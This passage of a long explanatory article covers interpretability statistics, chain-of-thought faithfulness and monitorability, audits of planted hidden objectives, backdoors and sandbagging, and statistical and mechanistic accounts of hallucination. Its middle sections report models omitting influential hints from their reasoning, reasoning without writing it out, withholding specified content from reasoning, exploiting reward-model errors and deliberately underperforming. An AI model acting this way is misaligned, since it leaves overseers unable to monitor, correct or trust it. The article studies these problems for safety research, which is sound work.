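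The usual correction for multiple tests would remove most of these. It helps less when a result is far above chance but would also appear in a random network. Suppose a probe detects positive reviews with 80% accuracy in a trained model, where guessing would give 50%, and the same probe reaches 72% in a copy with random weights, which still represents "dull" and "wonderful" differently. In this invented example, only 8 of the 30 points above chance reflect anything the model learned.

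The paper separates four problems that people often lump together:

- **Chance:** the finding comes from luck, or changes when someone repeats the analysis.
- **Poor fit:** even the best explanation of the chosen type describes the network badly.
- **Rival explanations:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as the results on circuits and causal abstraction showed.
- **The wrong measurement:** the researcher shows that a probe can read a property from the activations, then claims that the network computes or uses it.

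Random networks are good at exposing the wrong measurement, but they do little about rival explanations. For those, the paper recommends deciding in advance which questions an explanation has to answer. A question might be "What would the model output if we switched off this neuron?" The explanation $e$ then has an expected error of

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(m(q), e(q))\big]$$

where $\mu$ is the chosen mix of questions, $m(q)$ is what the model actually does, $e(q)$ is what the explanation predicts, and $D$ measures the difference. Interchange intervention accuracy, the score that Sutter and colleagues showed could be worthless, is $1 - L$ when the questions are swaps between two runs and each wrong prediction counts as 1.

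If two incompatible explanations both get 5% of the questions wrong, a researcher should report both, and can then look for new questions to which the explanations give different answers. Asking fewer questions cannot help distinguish explanations that answer every question correctly, because each still answers the remaining ones correctly.

The researcher should also score the same kind of explanation on altered copies of the network. A copy with one layer randomized can show whether the result depends on that layer, and a partly trained copy can show whether it was there before the model could do the task. If $k$ of $B$ altered copies score at least as well as the real network, the probability of a result this good by chance is estimated as

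$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

With 20 altered copies, none of which match the real network, $p$ is about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Many of these alterations need no extra training, so the check is practical even for large models.

Comparing against a random network is sensible, but the researchers admit that it is a weak test. An explanation that passes depends on what the model learned, but it can still be incorrect. Drori's nonsense task is more demanding in one respect, because it checks whether a method will find a rule that a *trained* model had no reason to learn. The statistical rules also let people choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, as long as they report the choice.

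The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses. That seems right, but a hypothesis found this way still needs testing before anyone relies on it.

### Hints that models don't mention

The explanation most people see is the one a model writes in its chain of thought. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested such explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 by asking the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer.

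If a model answers B to a question but switches to C when the prompt includes a hint pointing to C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In the remaining cases, the chain of thought typically gave other reasons for the answer.

Some switches would have happened without the hint, because models don't always give the same answer twice. The researchers estimated how many by looking at how often models switched to options that the hint didn't name. If a model switches to the hinted option on 40 questions and to each of the other wrong options on about 2, then roughly 2 of the 40 switches probably happened by chance. An adjustment of this size can't explain why the models didn't mention most hints.

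Unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than faithful ones, so brevity alone doesn't explain the models' failure to mention the hints. Both models mentioned hints less often on a harder set of questions.

This doesn't mean that three-quarters of what Claude wrote was false. A hint lets a model answer without working anything out, so there is little need for its text to mention the hint. But if a model can't do a long calculation internally, its text has to contain at least some of the work. The result is still a problem for anyone investigating an error, because many errors may have a cause similar to a hint, such as a user's mistaken remark that the model goes along with.

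The test is also narrow because it shows only whether a chain of thought leaves out one known influence. A chain of thought that mentions the hint could still be wrong about everything else.

### Readable reasoning as a design choice

Chain of thought can be informative because a transformer's layers run in sequence, and their number limits how many steps in a row the model can do before it produces a token. When the model writes an intermediate result, that result goes back in at the first layer, so the model can continue from it. If a problem needs more steps than the layers allow, part of the reasoning has to pass through the text.

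This makes written reasoning similar to built-in interpretability, because the output depends on the readable part. But the similarity holds only for problems the model can't solve without writing out its reasoning, and developers influence which problems those are.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper whose endorsers include Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, called this readability a fragile opportunity and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. "Monitorability" means roughly how well someone can detect what a model is doing, here from its written reasoning. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because a text can leave out much of the computation and still reveal that something is wrong.

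One such decision is how large a model to use. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, published in December 2025, OpenAI researchers found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and its reasoning is easier to monitor. But this takes more computing power overall, so readability involves a tradeoff here, as it does in weight-sparse models.

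A looped transformer sends its activations through the same layers several times, so it can do more steps of computation before it writes anything. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is built this way. Experts consulted by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) for its May 2026 report, *Loss of Oversight*, disagreed about whether designs that reason without text will become dominant.

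### How training changes the text

Training can directly damage a model's written reasoning. Rewarding reasoning that looks sensible or harmless will make the text look better, whether or not the computation behind it improves. OpenAI therefore tries not to grade the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

In 2026 the company reported that it had accidentally done so while training several released models. It investigated and concluded that the effects were probably not substantial. Redwood Research, an outside nonprofit that studies AI safety, assessed the company's evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and found it mostly reassuring. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

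Training can also make the text more informative. In December 2026 Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, described a method that rewards a chain of thought $C$ for what it reveals about the model's own output $Y$. They measure this by mutual information:

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the reasoning, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a model is equally likely to answer yes or no, and its reasoning always reveals which one it will give, the mutual information is one bit. The method needs no labels or monitor, so it doesn't train the model to satisfy a particular monitor.

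The researchers tried it on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less readable, and monitorability improved in each. It also helped with models they hadn't altered this way, for instance by making unsafe responses easier to predict from the models' reasoning.

This is promising for monitoring, but it doesn't solve the problem the hint experiments revealed. A chain of thought that argues at length for the hinted answer predicts the output perfectly but leaves out the reason for it. Text that agrees with the answer scores high on mutual information, even if it doesn't describe what caused the answer.

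### More reasoning goes unwritten

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to control what they wrote in their reasoning, but later models have been less reassuring.

Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they follow instructions about what their reasoning contains. Lower perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss, was associated with better unwritten reasoning, as were some changes to the architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. Neither measure is the same as monitorability, but the team expects models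 to become harder to monitor through their text as they grow more capable.

The link to pretraining loss is the hardest to address. A developer can avoid grading the chain of thought or using a looped architecture, but lowering pretraining loss is one of the main ways to make a model better.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post from September 2026, shows how quickly models have improved at reasoning without writing it down. The table gives the percentage of questions that each of two OpenAI models answered correctly this way.

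| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1 | 55 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |

Astra answered each question once, with a special prompt, while GPT-5.5 answered each one eight times. These differences in method are unlikely to account for gaps as large as those in the first four rows.

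In the lookup task, each answer determines where the model looks next. Astra could follow ten steps in a row, compared with the two Claude needed to get from Dallas to Austin. When a model can do ten steps without writing them out, researchers can learn less from its text about how it reached the answer, and they have to recover a longer computation from its activations.

The post also estimates that, without written reasoning, Astra probably starts to fail half the time on tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. But the tests contained too few long tasks for a reliable estimate. The researchers' initial figure was 150 minutes, which fell to about 19 when they added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all. The scores in the table are more reliable because they don't depend on this assumption.

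AISI found the same trend in its own tests. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra could, without writing out its working, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the earlier models AISI tested was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the institute's researchers write that some properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they expected.

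Longer reasoning is usually more informative, as OpenAI found, but its length alone doesn't show how much of the model's computation it describes. When the forum researchers added as many as 500 counting numbers ("1, 2, 3" and so on) to each question, Astra's score in competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contained no information about the problem, so the model presumably used the extra token positions to compute.

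OpenAI has acknowledged that Astra's written reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour than that of earlier models. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) points out that the company's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. Tomek Korbak, who also co-wrote that paper, was working at OpenAI when Astra came out. In a post quoted by The Stack, a technology news site, Korbak wrote that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now".

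### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Researchers can also train a behaviour into a model and see whether other people discover it. In March 2025 Anthropic published a blind audit of a Claude model that its researchers had trained to exploit errors in reward models, which score answers during training. Some of the training documents described made-up errors, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and the model learned to add chocolate where it didn't belong. It also exploited errors that it had read about but never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggests that it had learned a general objective rather than a list of habits.

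Four teams tried to find out what was wrong with the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. The three teams that had its weights and training data all found the objective. Their methods included searching the data, trying unusual prompts and looking at sparse autoencoder features. The fourth team, which could only send prompts to the model, didn't find the objective.

The result suggests that access matters, but four teams are too few to show how much. It also doesn't show how much the weights and the data each helped, because the same teams had both. The data may have made the task unusually easy, since it contained documents describing the errors the model exploited. A developer investigating a real failure can't count on finding such explicit documents.

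Fraser-Taliente and colleagues addressed part of this problem in 2026 with a benchmark in which AI agents audit a deliberately misaligned model from beginning to end. Agents that could use natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into English sentences, did better than agents with other tools and could succeed even without the training data.

A known answer is useful for testing this tool because the sentences it produces can sound convincing and still be wrong. An agent that believes a false sentence is likely to report the wrong objective and fail the audit. Agents can also repeat an audit many times, so researchers can estimate a success rate, whereas the human audit had only four results. But the benchmark used one misaligned model, and Anthropic developed both the tool and the test, so it is too early to say that the advantage will carry over to other models.

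Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron before and after the fine-tuning that had produced a hidden behaviour. Their test cases included backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a particular trigger is present, and models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. The changed neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Fine-tuning had mostly repurposed existing neurons, so a neuron's role in the original model was a clue to its role in the altered one. The method requires both versions of the model, which developers usually have but outsiders often don't.

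AISI set a harder task in a December 2025 auditing game, which tested ten ways to detect sandbagging. A model sandbags when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. One team prepared several models, some of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify the sandbagging ones but couldn't do so reliably. A little extra training on the task brought out the sandbagging models' hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the normal models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

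AISI could discover this only because it included normal models. An auditor who always reports a hidden objective will be right about every altered model, and a test without normal models would never reveal the false alarms. This is the dead-salmon problem again, and it applies to any benchmark that counts only successful discoveries.

Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually plant something they can describe in a sentence and add it in a separate round of training, so an auditor has a compact answer to look for. An ordinary error, such as a wrong date for Kalai's birthday, may have no single cause.

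## Why models hallucinate: the statistical argument

Kalai and colleagues attribute errors like the wrong birthday to the rarity of some facts in the training data and to tests that reward guessing, so their explanation doesn't require finding a cause inside the model. For an idealized kind of fact, they prove that rarity leads to errors even if everything in the training data is true. Their claim about tests is harder to establish because it depends on how developers respond to scores.

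### Recognizing a valid statement and writing one

Suppose a test requires sorting statements about birthdays into valid and false. Half are valid statements drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are drawn uniformly at random from all plausible errors. Any language model can take this test because it assigns every statement a probability. If there are $|E|$ plausible errors, we count the model as accepting a statement when its probability is above $1/|E|$ and rejecting it otherwise.

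Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that does badly on this test must also write errors:

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model writes an error, $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the share of the test it gets wrong, and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is, as the difference between the shares of its own output and of real text that it would accept.

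A model can fail the test by accepting an error, which means it gives that error a probability above $1/|E|$. The error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so each such mistake adds at least twice as much to the rate of false output as to the test error.

A model can also fail by rejecting valid statements. Suppose it rejects 30% of real text, which makes it wrong on 15% of the test. If it is calibrated, it would also reject about 30% of what it writes. Each valid statement in that 30% has probability at most $1/|E|$, so together they make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of the output. The rest of the 30% must be false.

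Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If a model gave too little probability to the statements it accepts, scaling all those probabilities up would lower its loss, and gradient descent normally finds such an easy improvement. This fits OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

The proof assumes error-free training text and a finite number of plausible statements. It doesn't require the model to predict one word at a time. But the bound is only informative when valid statements are hard to recognize and errors greatly outnumber them. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so the test error is close to zero and the bound allows a model that never misspells a word.

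### Birthdays that appear only once

Birthdays are different because no pattern connects a name to a date. If the training text never gives someone's birthday, a model can't do better than chance, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. The error rate then depends on how often questions are about people whose birthdays weren't in the training text.

Alan Turing found a simple way to estimate the chance that the next example will be about something new. Suppose 100 training examples each state a person's birthday, and 20 of them are about people who appear in no other example. Turing's estimate is that the next example has about a 20% chance of being about someone new. The idea is that if many people have appeared only once so far, many others probably haven't appeared yet.

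Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$. With $N$ training examples, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to each question, here 364. They summarize the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. (A base model is one that has finished pretraining but not the later stages that turn it into an assistant.)

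That summary is accurate only when $N$ is very large. For a perfectly calibrated model and a singleton rate of 20%, the bound is 18.9% with a billion examples but only 7.7% with a million. With 10,000 it is below zero, so it guarantees nothing. The bound can hardly be improved for large $N$, because the paper also describes a calibrated model whose error rate is barely above the singleton rate.

The model in the proof memorizes every birthday it has seen, including the singletons, which it has seen only once, so all its errors concern people it has never seen. The number of singletons only indicates how many such people there are. Real models may also forget facts they have seen once, which would add errors that the bound doesn't count.

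### Whether saying "I don't know" removes the bound

The theorem still holds when people in the training text sometimes say "I don't know". A calibrated model gives that answer about as often as it appears in the text, and guesses the rest of the time.

A model that says "I don't know" about every unseen person makes no errors. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because such a model is badly calibrated. In the birthday example, $\delta$ rises to about 20% and cancels the singleton rate. The theorem therefore describes a trade-off between matching the training text and avoiding errors. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program that answers from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". This program would never hallucinate, though it would be a poor assistant.

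The bound therefore doesn't apply directly to the three wrong dates from DeepSeek-V3, which came from a chat app and not a base model. It explains why pretraining would leave a model prone to guessing, but not why later training didn't stop it.

### Proofs that hallucination is unavoidable

Some theorems appear to make a stronger claim. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, start from a 2024 result by Kalai and Santosh Vempala that calibrated models must hallucinate, and ask whether giving up calibration helps. They prove that it doesn't, unless the model never says anything new. Let $g(U)$ be the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data, and $g(H)$ the probability that it produces a false one. For a chosen failure probability $\eta$, they show that with a probability of at least $1 - \eta$

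$$g(H) \ge g(U)\left(1 - \frac{K}{\eta |U|}\right)$$

where $K$ is the largest possible number of facts and $|U|$ the number of possible statements missing from the training data. True statements are rare among all possible ones, so the fraction is tiny, and nearly everything new that the model says must be false.

This result can't be right for real models, which write new and true sentences all the time. The theorem derives it by assuming that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Under that assumption, if the sum 48,213 + 5,904 isn't in the data, the correct total is no more likely than any other number. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays, but it rules out learning arithmetic or any other pattern. The theorem also includes no independent definition of truth. For a model trained on Wikipedia, anything that Wikipedia wouldn't contain counts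 as a hallucination.

Das and Srivastava also prove that any model with a nonzero chance of generating something new almost certainly has a nonzero chance of generating something false. Any transformer has that chance, because the softmax function gives every token some probability. A transformer that wrote one false sentence in a trillion would therefore still count as hallucinating.

Researchers tested the connection between novelty and error on very simple models that choose each word based on the previous one to six words. They trained the models on 2,350 customer reviews. Models that produced more new text also produced more text that judges didn't accept as a review. But a garbled review is different from a confident falsehood, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the pattern holds for modern language models. They add that feedback on outputs may reduce hallucination even in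 models that keep producing new text.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions from learning theory and from computability theory, which studies what programs can compute. One group proved that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. This is again a trade-off, and users who ask factual questions would usually accept a narrower range of answers to get fewer false ones. These results therefore give developers little reason to stop trying to reduce hallucinations.

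### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Suppose a model is 30% sure of an answer. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, guessing earns

$$0.3 \times 1 - 0.7 \times 3 = -1.8$$

and the model should abstain. In general, with a penalty of $L$, guessing is worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above $L/(1+L)$. That is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

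In 2025, Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from well-known leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which test knowledge, and SWE-bench, which tests programming. The exception was WildBench, where a language model marks conversations out of 10. Even there, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer containing a hallucination gets 5 or 6. Letting models search the web doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better whenever the search fails.

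The effect is large enough to reverse a comparison between two real models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, reports results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The table shows percentages, and its last column is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

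| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | −4.8 |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, although it is wrong more than three times as often.

This marking certainly rewards guessing, but it is less certain that the marking is why models still hallucinate. The authors point out that developers report these benchmarks when they release models, and argue that developers choose data and methods to improve their scores. But they didn't train the same model under different marking schemes to measure the effect. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on this test, so developers don't always follow the incentive. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in an explanation that puts much of the responsibility on benchmarks the whole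 industry uses.

### Telling the model what a mistake costs

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use, since a wrong date in a pub quiz matters less than a wrong weight limit for a lift. So Kalai and colleagues propose stating the marking scheme in each question, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when mistakes carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high.

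They tested the idea on four leading models of late 2025, using a simple check that reduces hallucinations. The model answers each question twice, judges whether its answers agree, and says "I don't know" if they don't. The table gives the average score per SimpleQA question with and without this check.

| Model | Usual marking | Usual marking, with check | Stated penalty of 1 | Stated penalty of 1, with check |
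|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Adding the check lowers every model's score under the usual marking but raises every score under the penalty, even if the models aren't told about the penalty. Telling them also helps, because they then hold back more of their bad guesses. Without the check, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when a penalty of 1 was unstated and 0.18 when it was stated.

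The models responded much too weakly to the stated penalties, though. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything. Stating the penalty for a mistake isn't enough if the model misjudges how likely it is to be wrong. The paper also acknowledges that users rarely specify how confident they want an answer to be, so a model that does well under open rubrics could still guess too freely in ordinary use.

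### Errors that rare facts don't explain

The singleton rate covers only facts that follow no pattern, but models also make errors that don't depend on rare facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1 got the count right by spelling the word out in its chain of thought. The general bound still covers such cases, since a model that can't recognize the right count will also write wrong ones. However, the bound doesn't predict which tasks will be hard for a model.

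Invented references fit the account poorly too. Books and articles usually appear in many places, such as reference lists and authors' web pages, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet models have been notorious for making them up. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that neural networks may be worse than a database at storing titles. That may be true, but it is a guess about how the network works internally, and the statistical argument was meant to avoid relying on such guesses.

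Models also invent details when they are given the relevant document. Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff* describes a small test from September 2026, run by a marketplace for AI services. It asked 16 models to extract details that were missing from web pages but resembled something on the page, such as a current price when only an old one was listed. The models made up an answer in 70.7% of cases. When the prompt told them to leave missing details blank and not to guess, this fell to 20.2%. The rarity of a fact can't explain these errors, because the page contained all the information the model needed to answer correctly. The large effect of one instruction fits the idea that models guess by default, although each model had only one run.

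Some errors occur on questions that a model usually gets right. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures the share of easy questions that models answer correctly every time. The best model scored 92.4%. If a model usually answers a question correctly, a missing fact is unlikely to explain its occasional failures.

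### Hallucination rates in late 2026

The best current figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, 67 out of 100, with 79% of its answers correct. This implies that it got about 12% of questions wrong and declined or only partly answered about 9%.

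This is a clear improvement within a few months. In earlier results from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% right and scored 43, which implies that it got about 24% wrong. Artificial Analysis has since removed the questions that had become too easy. That lowered most models' scores, so it is unlikely to explain the gain.

The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all answers that weren't correct, including refusals. Claude Fable 5.2's rate is about 57% (12 out of 21), while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest, at 4%. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly rather than declining when it lacks the correct answer. It doesn't measure how often a user will get a false answer, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In the earlier results, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest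 rate, at 1%. Kalai and colleagues note that it can be easier for a small model to identify what it can't answer. A model that learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one that learned a little has to assess each question.

Which model is best depends on the penalty. Suppose a model with a 4% rate answered half the questions correctly and so was wrong on 2%. With a penalty of 1, it would score 48, compared with 67 for Claude Fable 5.2. With a penalty of 9, it would score 32, and Claude Fable 5.2 would score −29.

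Benchmarks are slowly adopting penalties. In its February 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers. Artificial Analysis runs a test of legal work that gives no credit to a document containing a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. But of the roughly 40 benchmarks Artificial Analysis lists, only this test and AA-Omniscience mention hallucinations in their descriptions.

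### What a developer can predict

A developer who has the training data could use the singleton rate to estimate how often a base model will be wrong about some type of fact. An accurate estimate would be hard to get, because the theorem assumes that each fact is written in only one way, and real text states birthdays in many ways. The estimate would also apply only before the later stages of training. Still, it would give the developer reason to expect more errors about obscure people's birthdays than about capital cities, and to reward "I don't know" during those later stages.

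The statistical argument does not explain why DeepSeek-V3 answered "3 July". Kalai's birthday may be missing from the training data, or the data may include it but the model failed to store or retrieve it. The singleton rate is the same in both cases. Supplying the date would help in the first case, but in the second the developer would have to find out what went wrong inside the model.

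## What happens inside a model when it hallucinates

Researchers have traced one cause of invented answers step by step in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A familiar name can suppress the model's tendency to decline questions. This explains some false answers about well-known people, but it doesn't explain many other kinds of hallucination.

### A familiar name and a missing fact

Anthropic's first example is a question about Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't know. When Claude simply continues the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it guesses "Pickleball". When a user asks Claude the same question in a conversation, it apologizes and says that it can't find a record of such a person. The attribution graph shows why:

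1. Features related to sport activate others that promote the names of sports.
2. Features that are active in almost any conversation with a user activate a group of "can't answer" features.
3. The name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
4. The "can't answer" features outweigh the ones promoting a sport, so the model apologizes.

If the user asks about Michael Jordan instead, features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and Claude answers "Basketball".

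The researchers tested this account by changing the features. When they boosted the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified".

They then looked at an error that Claude made without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, who is less famous. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and none were active for Batson. Suppressing these features in the Karpathy prompt eventually made Claude decline, and boosting them in the Batson prompt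 made it invent a paper.

Changing the same features could both produce a false answer and remove one, which is good evidence that they are a cause of such answers. But the researchers had to push the features well outside the range seen in the original prompts. Contrary to one prediction, activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. Anthropic concludes that it has found only part of the mechanism, and the error about Karpathy's paper is the only natural one it traced this way.

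### Recognizing names in open models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models (2 and 9 billion weights) and in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), they asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They looked for sparse autoencoder features that were active for one group but not the other.

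The best features responded to real or invented entities across all four types. One responded to LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and another to the invented Wilson Brown, *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine". The most general features were in the middle layers. The autoencoders were trained on base models, but the features also affected the chat versions, so the later training probably reused a distinction the models had learned in pretraining.

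Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma chat model 100 questions about unknown entities. Boosting the "unknown" feature made the model refuse nearly all of them, and removing that feature's direction from the weights made it refuse far fewer. Boosting the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

These results support Anthropic's general finding that a familiarity signal helps determine whether a model answers, but they don't show that Gemma and Claude use the same circuit. In Gemma, the "unknown" feature has the stronger effect, while in Claude, activating the "unknown name" features didn't stop the model from answering about Jordan.

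The Gemma study also examined attention, which attribution graphs take as given. When the model recalls a fact, certain attention heads read information from the position of the name. These heads attended less to unknown names. Boosting the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to a known name, so the feature seems to interfere with recall as well as the decision to answer.

### Errors that resemble correct recall

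A familiarity signal doesn't indicate whether a particular fact is correct. Suppose a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The model has learned a lot about Obama, and his link to Chicago is real, but he wasn't born there.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, distinguished "associated" errors, which depend on something the model has learned about the subject, from "unassociated" errors, which are guesses. LLaMA-3-8B got 8,787 of their 12,293 factual prompts wrong. For each error, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. They classed the error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

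By this definition, 16% of the errors were associated. That is probably an underestimate, since some correct answers must fall below the average. The share was higher for popular subjects, at about 29%.

Inside the model, associated errors looked much like correct recall. Detectors that use internal states or the model's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.48 to 0.69 on them, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated errors. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Training the model to decline worked on 82% of unassociated errors but only 33% of associated ones.

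This seriously limits the idea that models "know what they don't know". The signal inside the model seems to reflect whether it is recalling something, which often coincides with being right but is not the same. The three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai look more like guesses than false recall, because a strong false link to one date would probably have produced that date each time. If so, a detector would have a good chance of catching them.

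### Probes for unsupported names and dates

The most thorough test of such detectors on long answers is *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). The team trained probes to flag invented names, dates and references as the model writes them. For each token, the probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the token's list of activations in a late layer, $w$ and $b$ are the weights and constant that the probe learns, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability.

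Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the training examples using web search. Its labels matched a person's in 84% of 50 cases. In a test on Wikipedia passages with planted errors, the procedure found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

The table gives AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B. Semantic entropy, the older method in the first column, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. The last column shows results for a stronger probe that also makes small trainable changes to the model.

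| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Stronger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The medical and mathematical questions weren't in the training data, so the probes carry over to new subjects fairly well. They carry over less well from short answers to long ones. In a smaller model, probes trained only on trivia had an AUC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

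An AUC of 0.90 is still too low for many uses. On long answers, the stronger probe catches about 70% of unsupported items when set to wrongly flag 10% of supported ones. Among 1,000 names and dates, of which 100 are invented, it would catch about 70 and wrongly flag 90. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever the probe's score got too high, but reducing false answers meaningfully this way also lost about half of the correct ones. The probes also don't target false relations between real things, such as crediting Karpathy with someone else's paper.

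### What a probe can detect without finding the cause

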